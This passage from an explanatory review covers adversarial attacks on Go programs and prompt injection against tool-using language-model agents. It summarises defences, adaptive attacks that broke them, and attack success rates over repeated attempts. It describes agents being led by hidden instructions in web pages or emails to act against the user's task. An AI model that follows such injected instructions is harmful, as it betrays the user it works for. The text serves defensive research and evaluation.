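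They also suggest training methods that look for an equilibrium between the two players. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some support for this in a different two-player game. It froze each policy and trained a PPO opponent to exploit it, and almost all the policies from two-player training methods were harder to exploit than a policy from single-player training. In StarCraft II, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a game-theoretic defence called PATROL and found that its robustness collapsed when the attackers retrained and their number changed.

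The nine-round training also made KataGo a weaker player. With 4,096 visits each, the original network beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games. Perfect play would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so the trade-off is not inherent to Go. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of ordinary strength by playing 18 per cent of the victim's training games against an adversary.

### Robustness as the attacker's cost

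Instead of a radius, Tseng and colleagues measure how much computing it takes to train an adversary that wins a given share of games without using more search than the victim. Winning half the games never takes more computing than training the victim did, because an attacker with that much computing can train an equally good player. For the nine-round victim at 512 visits, the table shows that winning half the games takes at most 5 per cent of the computing used to train the victim.

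Experiments can show that a policy takes little effort to beat, but not that it takes a lot, because there may be an easier attack that nobody has found.

Under another of their definitions, a system is human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do substantially better. None of the Go programs met this standard, because an amateur can stop all of these attacks. A third definition is based on how quickly extra search reduces a program's losses.

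### Agents that read hostile text

A language model becomes a policy when it can use tools. Its observations are the user's request and tool outputs such as web pages and emails, and its actions include clicking, sending and deleting. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in the tool outputs so that the agent follows them instead of doing the user's task. This differs from a jailbreak, where the user tries to get around the model's rules. The number of changed words would be a poor substitute for a norm, since adding "not" can reverse an instruction.

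*PIPETTE* (2026) defines adversarial training for such agents as updating the model on contaminated inputs until it ignores the injected instructions and finishes the user's task. Methods differ in their training objective. StruQ trains the model to reproduce the correct actions, while SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train it to prefer a response that serves the user over one that serves the attacker. SecOPD trains the model to imitate a teacher that sees the uncontaminated input. Like the smoothness penalty for robots, this encourages the model to act the same with or without an attack. But SecOPD can compare the two actions only on the injections in its training data, not over a whole perturbation set.

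### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Such tests usually reuse a fixed list of attacks or run a standard search with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and gradients. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

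Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents, succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2 per cent of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The attacks on StruQ and on Circuit Breakers, which trains against jailbreaks, succeeded in every case tested. Defences without adversarial training did little better. For two that rely on careful prompting, the attack success rate rose from about 1 per cent under fixed attacks to over 95 per cent under adaptive ones, and the best of four filters let 71 per cent of attacks through. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

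These rates come from attackers with many tries and a lot of computing power, so they don't measure how often an ordinary malicious web page would succeed. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using the rates to rank the defences, which they tested on different tasks.

They compare the trained defences to image classifiers trained on weak or precomputed perturbations. They think adversarial training gives real robustness only if it optimises the attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack it covers. The Go experiments suggest that even this may not be enough when each new attack takes a lot of compute to find.

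### Attackers inside the training loop

OpenAI trains the agent in its Atlas browser this way. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. The attacker can test an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before finalising it. Some of its attacks steered the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trains the agent on the successful attacks, and has released a version trained like this to all Atlas users. The post gives no success rates, and OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

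*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and a defender together and keeps old versions of both as opponents, so that neither adapts only to the latest version of the other. It then fine-tunes the defender on examples checked for both safety and completion of the user's task.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that such joint training made jailbreaks less successful. Two attacks that write readable prompts succeeded 45.0 and 48.8 per cent of the time against the original model, and 7.2 and 10.0 per cent after training. The success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent. These attacks respond to the model's answers, but they are standard methods that nobody had redesigned for this defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this kind of test too weak.

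Latent adversarial training avoids the search through text by perturbing the network's internal activations. Since activations are numbers, the adversary can again follow gradients and be limited to a radius, as in FreeLB's attacks on word embeddings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, 2024) distinguishes an untargeted version, which maximises the loss on examples of good behaviour, from a targeted one, which uses knowledge of a specific failure. The targeted version protected against jailbreaks better than a strong earlier method and needed orders of magnitude less computation. Tseng and colleagues mention latent training as a possible way to reduce the computation that attacks need in Go. However, a limit on activations doesn't translate into a limit on text, so robustness within the radius doesn't guarantee robustness to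 the text an attacker can write.

### Success rates by number of attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts would succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Some developers now publish success rates for repeated attempts in system cards, the safety reports for new models. The table compares measured rates with those the formula predicts. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

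| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks work half the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. A single attempt then has a 5 per cent chance of success on a randomly chosen task, but the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is only about 10 per cent. Even so, the success rate for single attempts can greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

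The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Safeguards reduced the 78.6 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 57.1 per cent, and in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks made directly in the chat and higher rates against those delivered through tools and external content. Developers also differ in what they publish. Comparing reports for an earlier generation of models, VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave results for four kinds of environment and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google gave none.

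The best results have improved quickly. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier gives a rate of 16.5 per cent on the same test for Muse Spark, the most robust model from any other developer. These rates are for complete models, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from adversarial training.

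In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If none of $n$ independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95 per cent confidence), or 2.3 per cent for 129 scenarios. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts to hijack one assistant failed. The same formula gives an upper bound of 0.05 per cent, but only for attempts like those already made. Willison thinks such training makes attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

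### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

Whether the attack comes through an opponent, hostile text or perturbed observations, the attacker can keep learning after the policy's training ends. This is why defences that withstood one adversary so often failed against the next, both for the simulated robots in earlier sections and for KataGo. In each case, the attacker also benefits from repetition, through many steps in an episode or many attempts on an agent.

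False observations can reduce the reward of even the best possible policy, as in the three-state example. In Go, however, the policy sees the true position and a best move always exists. The attacks on KataGo led to blunders that an amateur would not make. The losses were therefore avoidable in principle, but training failed to find a policy that avoids them.

An agent that reads a hostile page is usually in a similar position, since the right action is to carry on with the user's task. This changes when the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in a document. The agent must then judge which instructions the user would want it to follow, and a well-written injection may look just like a legitimate step.
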